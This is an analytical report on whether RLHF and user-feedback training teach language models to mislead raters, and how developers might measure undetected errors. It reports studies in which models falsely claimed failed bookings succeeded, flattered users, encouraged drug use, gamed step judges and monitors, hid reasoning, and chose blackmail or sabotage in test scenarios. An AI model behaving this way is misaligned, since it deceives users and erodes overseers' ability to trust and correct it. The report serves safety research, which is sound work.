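Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the strongest criticism of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows models doing so under ordinary RLHF, because they found two serious problems in the code for the reading task.

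One problem was that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The other was that the model in training was given only the first part of the passage, because the code cut the text off at 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

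A model that can rarely work out the right answer can still learn to argue well for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models chose one letter about 98% of the time, either A or B depending on the run. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment.

They then gave the full passages to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model had instructions about telling genuine quotations from invented ones. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

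Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, but their results don't support so strong a claim. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern did not return. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have been enough to remove it, and the researchers didn't test which. The full passages do seem to explain most of the gain in accuracy.

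Their experiment covered only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that their code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit might teach a model to write dense code, which people find hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect.

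The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor. They added that real raters with little time can't check a long article either. They still call the deception unintended, on the grounds that they neither prompted the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They also said that developers who can't afford as much computing power as the largest companies often cut long texts.

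This defense is somewhat persuasive, because a reward model that never sees the passage resembles a rater who sees only a log of what an AI agent did, and such raters exist. But the published paper describes a standard RLHF pipeline, and its main text doesn't explain that the reward model lacked the passage or that the model being trained saw only a fragment. A table in the appendix omits the passage from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out the design from the table. Chandna and colleagues add that in earlier experiments, people who judged arguments without the text had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

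### What the criticism leaves standing

The repaired experiment shows that a model can learn to answer correctly when the correct answer is available to both the model and its reward. It doesn't show that people would catch more of the remaining errors. Nobody has measured how convincing the errors are in the 28% of answers that a 72%-accurate model gets wrong. Accuracy and the miss rate can rise together, as they did in the first worked example of training on approval.

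However, the rise of about 24 points on the reading task cannot be used to predict what ordinary RLHF would do. That model could seldom find the correct answer, so making its answers look right was almost the only way to raise its reward. A model that can find the correct answer can also raise its reward by giving it. How much such a model would still gain by making its errors convincing is unknown.

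The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward depended at least partly on correctness. A program had to pass two real tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all the tests, correctness rose, so the model was capable of writing better programs. When they used only the two easiest tests as the reward, the model got better at getting past evaluators but hardly better at solving problems. Zhang's experiment with weak tests had a more reassuring outcome, but it used about three tests per task, whereas Wen and colleagues deliberately picked the two that most programs could pass. Training probably rewards more wrong programs when the tests are easier.

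Together, the results suggest that training on approval can make errors more convincing when the model can't produce the correct answer or the reward can't detect it. People then miss more of those errors. The experiment can't show how often these conditions occur in real training. A developer can fix the bug that caused the problem in the reading task, but the same problem would arise without a bug when questions are at the edge of a model's ability or raters have no practical way to check the work.

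### Training on feedback from users

Developers also train models on feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks on an answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment.) They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe, talk to users played by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it on those users' ratings.

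In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when a user wanted encouragement, and to agree strongly with extreme political views.

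These results bear on the fourth premise. At the start of training, the model behaved well almost all the time in most settings, and new behavior arose only through random sampling, but harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. A developer who finds almost no errors of some kind in a base model therefore can't conclude that training will never produce them. Problematic behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

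When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful answers, the model learned to recognize those users from clues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone reading 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find two such users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the harmful behavior, because the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

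Williams and colleagues also tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began steering users away from booking instead. This behavior was harder for the filter to detect, so training still rewarded it.

The experiment measured an increase in bad behavior, mostly as judged by another AI model. It did not measure a change in how often people miss that behavior. In the booking setting, the simulated user could not catch a lie when rating because the researchers had hidden the evidence. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, who reveal a good deal about themselves. A model usually has no information about which rater will see its answer, so it can only learn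 tricks that work on raters on average.

#### Persuading an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. An audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between two versions of a message, and training reinforced the version that most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description, biography or news article they were based on. GPT-4o then checked each message against its source for false or misleading claims.

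| Messages with false or misleading claims | Before training | After training on choices | After training on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
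| Social media posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, the largest of which is 188.6%. In that case, false posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts, or about three more in every hundred. A typical error was small and hard to notice without the source. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail it had made up. Llama's posts became more truthful as they became more popular, so winning approval doesn't always require more falsehood.

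The smaller differences depend heavily on the AI judge. In *Position*, a critique of research on AI misbehavior, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same outputs with different AI judges and cutoffs, and the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. El and Zou ran a different kind of experiment, averaged three runs of their judge and had people validate its accuracy, but a change from 2.28% to 2.41% is still weak evidence.

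In one further test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, not whether its claims were true. The study therefore found more errors in most cases and more approval from people in one case, but it did not measure a human miss rate.

#### Agreeing with the user

Research on sycophancy has a similar gap. Sharma and colleagues analyzed human preference data from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that training against a model of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. This is evidence of a biased reward and more errors. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model could mislead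 people, but Wen and colleagues note that the prompt told the model to deceive them, so the test can't show what ordinary training does to the miss rate. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from training on feedback, since models also learn it from the text they are first trained on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also endorsed people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

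The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings may therefore not have been the only cause.

Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison with the old model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to trust the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

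The live comparison was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had just started using as a reward. If users tend to rate flattering answers higher, that bias affects both the training and the test, and a more flattering model scores as an improvement.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, yet by Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. People who enjoy one flattering answer may well object once they notice that every answer flatters them. If so, the failure to catch the problem earlier came more from rating answers one at a time than from the users themselves.

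OpenAI published no error rate or miss rate from before or after the update. The only result it reports from users before release is that they liked the model, and it says answers became more sycophantic but gives no count. The case shows that approval can mislead a developer about a real product, but it doesn't show whether the miss rate changed or by how much.

### The measurement that is still missing

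No 2026 study appears to measure how often people miss a model's errors before and after training. Related work does not make this comparison. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, most of a panel of non-expert judges preferred the trained model's answer on 50.7% of prompts and the original model's on 8.7%. This result measures approval, and the paper presents it only as a small diagnostic check. The test in which Wu swapped people's choices did not compare a model before and after training.

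The closest companion to the study by Wen and colleagues is an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a model in two roles on math problems with known answers. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller AI checker rated as correct. In the other role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the checker rated as correct. Between rounds, they retrained the checker to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people judged the deliberately wrong solutions less accurately, even though the model had been trained against the checker and not against people. They judged the solutions from the helpful role more accurately.

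Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded deception, so their result shows what strong pressure can do rather than what ordinary RLHF does. It also shows that errors selected to fool one judge can fool another, which matters to developers who train with one group of raters and test with a different one. The better results in the helpful role depended on known answers, because the reward there required solutions to be both correct and convincing.

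## What process-level assurance has to add

An old miss rate can badly understate how many errors get past raters, so besides inspecting a model's answers, a developer may want evidence about how the model produces them. We can call this process-level assurance. Manufacturers have relied on it for decades, and some people now recommend it for AI. But its standard tools assume that measuring defects doesn't change their causes, and RLHF breaks that assumption.

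### Building quality into the product

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught Japanese managers in 1950, later condensed his advice into 14 points. In the third, as given in the University of Cambridge's *Deming's 14 points*, he tells managers to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality, and to build quality into the product so that they no longer need mass inspection. Inspectors find a bad part only after the factory has paid to make it, and they miss some bad parts. If a factory halves every kind of defect, it also halves the number that reach customers, even if its inspectors still miss 18% of them.

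Baudin (2012), in *Deming’s Point 3 of 14*, notes that Deming named integrated circuits as an exception because nobody knew how to make them without defects, so manufacturers still had to sort the good ones from the bad. Language models are in the same position, because nobody knows how to train one that never makes an error. Baudin adds that carmakers kept their inspections after adopting Deming's advice in the 1980s, but used them mainly to learn about the process and control it.

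Deming recognized that people respond to measurement. In his tenth and eleventh points, he told managers to abolish production targets and numerical goals, partly because demands for zero defects turn workers and managers into adversaries. A factory can keep producing after it drops a quota, but RLHF can't drop its target, because without the approval score the training has nothing to maximize.

### Watching the process with control charts

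Engineers use control charts to check whether a process has changed. They plot a measurement over time, such as the share of defective parts in each batch. IEEE's *Control charts* describes the usual layout, with a center line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. Variation inside the limits usually comes from causes built into the process, while a point outside them suggests something new, such as a worn tool. Open Oregon's *12.1 Introduction to Control Charts* explains that engineers should also investigate a systematic pattern inside the limits, such as a long run of points on one side of the center line.

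The teaching material *SPC overview* describes these new causes as occurring "seemingly at random". That is reasonable for tool wear, which doesn't depend on what the chart is likely to show, but training on approval changes a model in the direction that raters are least likely to notice.

In the earlier example, raters prefer hidden errors to correct answers. At β = 5, they catch errors in 2.0% of outputs and miss errors in another 11.7%. If the developer plots the share of outputs with caught errors in batches of 1,000, the control limits are about 0.7% and 3.3%. If further training raises β to 10, raters catch errors in 1.2% of outputs, which is still inside the limits, but miss errors in 21.9%. A run of low points would look like progress on the chart, though it might eventually prompt an investigation.

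### Validating what inspection cannot verify

Some products can't be fully inspected. Nobody can test a sealed syringe for sterility without opening it, so the manufacturer has to show in advance that its sterilization process works. One way is to put resistant bacterial spores in with the syringes and check that the process kills them.

People often call a process "special" when nobody can readily or economically confirm that its output meets requirements, according to a marked-up final draft of ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026). This is the new edition of ISO 9001, the general international quality standard. ISO announced September 16, 2026 as the publication date for the finished edition, according to Brunato's *ISO 9001:2026 to be Published on September 16, 2026*. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* says the core principles of the 2015 edition remain intact.

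Clause 7.5.6 of the medical device standard ISO 13485, *Validation of processes for production and service provision*, requires manufacturers to validate any process whose output they can't or don't verify afterward, and whose faults would therefore appear only in use. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Quality Management System Regulation* made this standard part of American device rules on February 2, 2026.

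FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) states that drug makers can't adequately assure quality by testing finished products alone. It defines validation as collecting evidence, from design through commercial production, that a process can consistently deliver a good product. The manufacturer first designs the process and learns what makes its results vary, then tests it at commercial scale with the real equipment and staff and more sampling than usual. During routine production, the manufacturer keeps checking that the process remains under control.

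A hurried rater can't fully verify many of a language model's answers, so the case for validating the process that produces them is strong. But showing that a training process gives consistent results isn't enough, because RLHF could consistently produce models that earn high approval while their answers are full of errors that raters miss.

The FDA guidance does cover factories that measure a material as they make it and automatically adjust the equipment to keep the result steady. The FDA advises these manufacturers to focus on validating the measurement system and the control loop that acts on its measurements. In RLHF, the raters and the reward model are the measurement system, and the training algorithm is the control loop.

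Suppose a dryer runs until a sensor reads 2% moisture in a powder, but the sensor reads one percentage point too low. Every batch will then contain 3% moisture while the sensor shows 2%. More readings from the same sensor can't reveal the error, but one accurate laboratory measurement can.

The laboratory has an easier job than a developer because it knows what to measure. The dryer changes only the moisture, so a faulty sensor can cause only one kind of error. RLHF can change an answer's facts, tone, length and structure together, and it strengthens any combination that raters approve of. A developer who checks only for excessive confidence may miss errors that training has hidden in some other way.

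### RLHF is a production step

*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, applies Deming's third point to AI. It argues that developers depend too heavily on inspection, and lists four examples: red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), evaluation suites, output filters, and RLHF. It describes RLHF as something developers apply to behavior after the model has produced it.

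That description is accurate for each answer but misleading about the process. A filter that blocks a bad answer leaves the model unchanged, whereas RLHF makes the model less likely to write such an answer again. The advice to "move from inspection to process" therefore doesn't help by itself. Developers who use RLHF already let inspectors steer the production process, which is why the raters' mistakes affect the product.

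The essay is right that AI inspectors miss some faults and can check only a tiny share of what a widely used model writes. It proposes instead to monitor and correct a model's internal state before a bad output appears, using a product its author is developing. It gives no technical details or test results. Any such system also needs a detector for bad internal states, which will have its own miss rate. Wen and colleagues' internal detector did little better than guessing on their model trained with RLHF.

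In a reply dated April 30, 2026, a reader named Remy Wehrung objects that safety in mature industries combines good design, monitoring during operation and oversight afterward. Combining the three is a better guide for developers than choosing between inspection and design, but each of the three still has to work on errors that training has selected because raters miss them.

### Measuring the miss rate again

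The most direct remedy is to measure the miss rate again on the trained model's own errors. The developer takes a random sample of outputs, has raters judge them under ordinary conditions, and compares the verdicts with ground truth. If nobody trains the model further and users keep asking similar questions, its mix of errors should stay roughly constant, so the developer can use the new miss rate as a factory would.

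This takes a lot of checking because a good model makes few errors. In the first worked example of training on approval, errors fell to 5.7% of outputs while the miss rate rose from 18% to 79%. To find 100 errors, the developer would have to check about 1,750 outputs against ground truth. If raters had missed 79 of those 100, the true miss rate would probably lie between 70% and 86%.

That range makes the result imprecise when the developer uses the miss rate to scale up a count of caught errors. Raters catch errors in 1.2% of this model's outputs, so a miss rate of 70% would imply undetected errors in about 3% of outputs, and a miss rate of 86% would imply about 7%. The same 1,750 checks also give a direct estimate of 4.5% (79 undetected errors), with a likely range of 3.6% to 5.6%. For a single model, it is therefore better to report the share of undetected errors in the sample than to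 calculate it from the miss rate.

#### Why planted errors can mislead

Planting known errors among a model's outputs takes much less work, because the developer already knows which ones are wrong. But the measured miss rate depends on where the errors come from. If the developer in the example planted errors collected from the base model, nine-tenths of them would be visible errors, and raters would miss 18% of them, just as before. The developer would learn that the raters hadn't changed, but not that they miss 79% of the trained model's errors.

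Planted errors can still show whether raters have become tired or careless, and they can measure how often raters miss a known kind of hidden error. Manufacturers can test sterilization in a similar way, using spores that are harder to kill than anything they expect on a syringe. But an AI developer can't be sure of having planted the errors that are hardest to catch, because training may have favored a kind that nobody has recognized.

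#### When ground truth has the same weakness

Even checking the model's own outputs is only as reliable as the ground truth. Suppose the experts who supply it overlook half of the hidden errors in the example but notice every visible one. They would find errors in 3.3% of outputs instead of 5.7%, and calculate a miss rate of 70% instead of 79%. Their miss rate would be fairly close, but their estimate of undetected errors would be 2.3% of outputs, about half the true figure, because errors that both experts and raters overlook don't appear in the data.

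### Adding a second rater

A developer could require two raters to approve each answer before releasing it. If each rater independently missed 18% of errors, both would miss about 3% (0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.032).

However, the raters in the worked example each pass 10% of visible errors and 90% of hidden ones. Two such raters together would miss 1% of visible errors and 81% of hidden ones. They would miss 9% of the base model's errors overall, three times as many as the simple calculation suggests. After training, when most errors are hidden, they would miss 70%, compared with 79% for one rater.

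A second rater would cut undetected errors only from 4.5% to 4.0% of outputs. Each rater also wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, so the share of outputs that are correct but rejected would rise from 4.7% to 9.2%. These figures assume that the raters catch hidden errors independently. If both tended to miss the same ones, the second rater would help even less.

A second rater with different weaknesses would be far more useful. One who caught 90% of hidden errors and 90% of visible ones would reduce the pair's miss rate on the trained model to 8%. For a program, this might be someone who runs difficult tests while the first rater reads the code. The advantage can shrink if the developer starts rewarding the model for both raters' approval, because training will then favor errors that get past both.

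People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else will check too. Baudin explains that this dilution of responsibility is one reason Deming considered repeated inspection a poor filter for defects. Having raters work separately and holding each responsible for their own verdicts may reduce the problem.

### Checks that never enter training

A held-out check is a test or rater whose verdicts the developer never uses to train or select the model, so training can't directly reward the model for getting errors past it. The check can therefore reveal errors that exploit a weakness specific to the training raters, such as a tendency to trust a certain writing style.

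New raters don't automatically provide this protection, because errors selected to fool one judge can also fool another, as happened in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Different people should perform the check, and it should be able to detect errors that the training raters miss.

Held-out checks also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 5.7%, and has perfectly accurate experts check 1,750 outputs from each. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest will be about 4.7% on average. A developer who releases that version and reports its measured rate will understate its true error rate, even though nobody trained the model on the experts' verdicts.

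Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to slow this down in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst works freely with one set of data and can consult a second, held-out set only through an algorithm. For each question, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the answer from the first set, which reveals almost nothing new about the second. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. After a limited number of these held-out answers, the analyst needs new data.

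This method protects against lucky samples, but not against a checker's blind spots. If the held-out checkers repeatedly miss one kind of error, they would miss it in a fresh sample too. Choosing the version they rate best will then tend to favor one with more errors of that kind, much as best-of-N selection favors individual answers that fool a rater. Correcting for the blind spot requires a different kind of checker.

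### Giving raters more information

Developers can also make hidden errors easier to see, for example by giving raters more time, the source behind an answer, or a complete record of what an AI agent did. Swedish laboratories did something similar when they changed their tests to detect the chlamydia variant.

Suppose raters in the worked example get such help before training begins and pass 50% of hidden errors instead of 90%. The next table also shows the case where the help works on only three-quarters of the base model's hidden errors and raters still pass 90% of the rest. β is 5 in every case.

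| | No help | Help with all hidden errors | Help with three-quarters of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate before training | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Miss rate after training | 79% | 28% | 57% |
| Undetected errors after training, as a share of all outputs | 4.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Giving raters better information barely changes the miss rate before training, because hidden errors are then only a tenth of all errors. It makes a large difference after training, because hidden errors no longer earn almost as much approval as correct answers. A developer who judged the information only by its effect on the base model's miss rate would think it hardly worth providing.

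The last column shows that the remedy can fall short. The errors that remain hard to see were 1% of the base model's outputs, but after training they account for about three-quarters of all undetected errors. The developer would have to discover this kind of error and help raters detect it too.

The developer also has to update the reward model with ratings from the better-informed raters. Otherwise, training will continue to rely on the old ratings and favor errors that these raters would reject.

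### Rewarding steps instead of results

Developers can have people or a reward model judge each step of the work instead of rewarding only the final answer. This can expose an answer that is correct by luck or follows from bad reasoning. It also gives the model feedback on which step was wrong, rather than only on the answer as a whole.

Early results with school mathematics problems were encouraging. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues reduced the share of solutions with faulty reasoning, among those that reached the right final answer, from 14.0% in the best earlier results to 3.4%. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers with less labeling, but keeping reasoning errors low required either judgments of the steps or a reward model that imitated such judgments.

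Later evidence is less favorable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek lists rewards for individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts to train a reasoning model. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. When they used a model to judge steps, the model in training learned to exploit the judge. They instead rewarded correct final results in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks were available.

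Judging steps can also produce many false alarms. If a rater wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently each time, a solution with 20 correct steps has a 33% chance of at least one rejection. A model could raise its reward by writing fewer steps, or by combining several into one that is harder to check.

Written steps may also leave out some of the reasoning that produced the answer, so raters who judge those steps may not see all of it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

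His team is putting more effort into inspecting models' internal activity, which may reveal what the text leaves out. But models can learn to game any monitor once developers use its outputs as a training signal. Step-based rewards are still useful where steps are easier to check reliably than whole answers, but the raters' judgments still shape what the model produces.

### Limiting optimization pressure

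Another option is to stop training earlier or keep the model closer to the base model, so that it has less opportunity to exploit its raters. Whether this reduces undetected errors depends on how raters treat hidden errors compared with correct answers. The table shows both worked examples at two levels of optimization pressure, with errors as a share of all outputs.

| | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
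| **Raters approve correct answers more often** | | |
| Total errors | 14.5% | 5.7% |
| Undetected errors | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| **Raters approve hidden errors more often** | | |
| Total errors | 19.2% | 13.7% |
| Undetected errors | 8.1% | 11.7% |

In the first case, a limit of β = 2 would make the product worse by both measures. In the second, it would prevent almost a third of the undetected errors but leave more errors overall. A developer who expects users to check answers carefully might prefer fewer total errors, while one whose users will trust every approved answer should worry more about the undetected ones.

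The developer can't use the approval score to make this choice, because the score rises with β in both cases. The developer has to check outputs against ground truth at several points during training and stop when undetected errors begin to rise. These checks influence which model the developer keeps, so a final estimate needs new outputs and, ideally, a different kind of check.

### Whether better training carries over

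A more ambitious form of process-level assurance would train a model to understand why some behavior is wrong, in the hope that it would also behave well where nobody checks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with this approach. The researchers placed models in fictional scenarios where an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions after different kinds of additional training.

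| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of those cases with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

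Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on that test but did not reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes bad behavior harder to detect without making it much less common. In this report's terms, such training raises the test's miss rate. The audits were a held-out check, and without them the developer would have had only the improved test result.

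Training on the advice data generalized further. In these conversations a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, so they looked quite different from the test, in which the AI had to act. Claude then rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. The model trained on this data also did best in an older version of Anthropic's audit. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, harmful actions in the test rose to 19%.

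The experiment doesn't fully establish that teaching reasons makes good behavior carry over, because the training sets differed in other ways. The larger set of test-like cases also contained reasoning about values, yet the model trained on it did worse in the audit than the one trained on advice. The advice data may therefore have helped as much because it was unlike the test as because it gave reasons. Training material unlike the test helped in another experiment too, where documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not resemble the test.

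One smaller result bears directly on human ratings. The researchers tried choosing training examples with the reward model that Anthropic was using for RLHF at the time, and this worked even less well than having an AI judge simply remove examples of bad behavior. They think the reward model was poor at recognizing good behavior in these scenarios. A reward model that works well enough for ordinary conversations may therefore work poorly when an AI has to act.

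Lindsey, also writing from Anthropic, is more cautious seven months later. He writes that alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developers want, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues describe methods that did unusually well and acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations. But given Lindsey's assessment, it is unwise to assume that a method will carry over because it has done so before.

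Training toward a test can improve more than the test score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several public safety tests at once. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Using several tests may have helped, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. However, the researchers chose problems that existing tests measure, so their results are weaker evidence about errors that nobody has yet learned to recognize.

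Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards when training encourages it. RLHF encourages this when raters prefer answers whose errors are hidden, so a developer can't count on lessons about good behavior to cancel the effect.

### Requalifying after each training run

Drug makers have to keep their processes under control as materials, equipment and staff change. FDA's 1987 *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation*, which preceded the current guidance, listed a system for timely revalidation. According to its foreword, the draft of ISO's new general standard also strengthens the requirements for managing change.

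For a model trained on ratings, every further training run is such a change, even if the developer uses the same raters, instructions and algorithm. Earlier training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents that described different principles. They then gave both models identical training in how to behave, and the models adopted different values. A developer therefore can't assume that a familiar training procedure will have the same effect on a new base model.

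Requalification means measuring the undetected errors of each new version before release. A developer who updates a model every two weeks and checks 1,750 outputs each time would need about 45,000 ground-truth verdicts a year. Smaller samples take less work but reveal only large changes. With 400 outputs, a true rate of 4.5% would typically produce an estimated range of about 3% to 7%. That would probably be enough to show that undetected errors had doubled since the last version, but not that they had risen by a quarter.

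Developers could save money by checking a small sample after minor updates and a large one after any change to the raters, the reward or the amount of training. This is somewhat risky because changes that look harmless individually can cause problems together, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.
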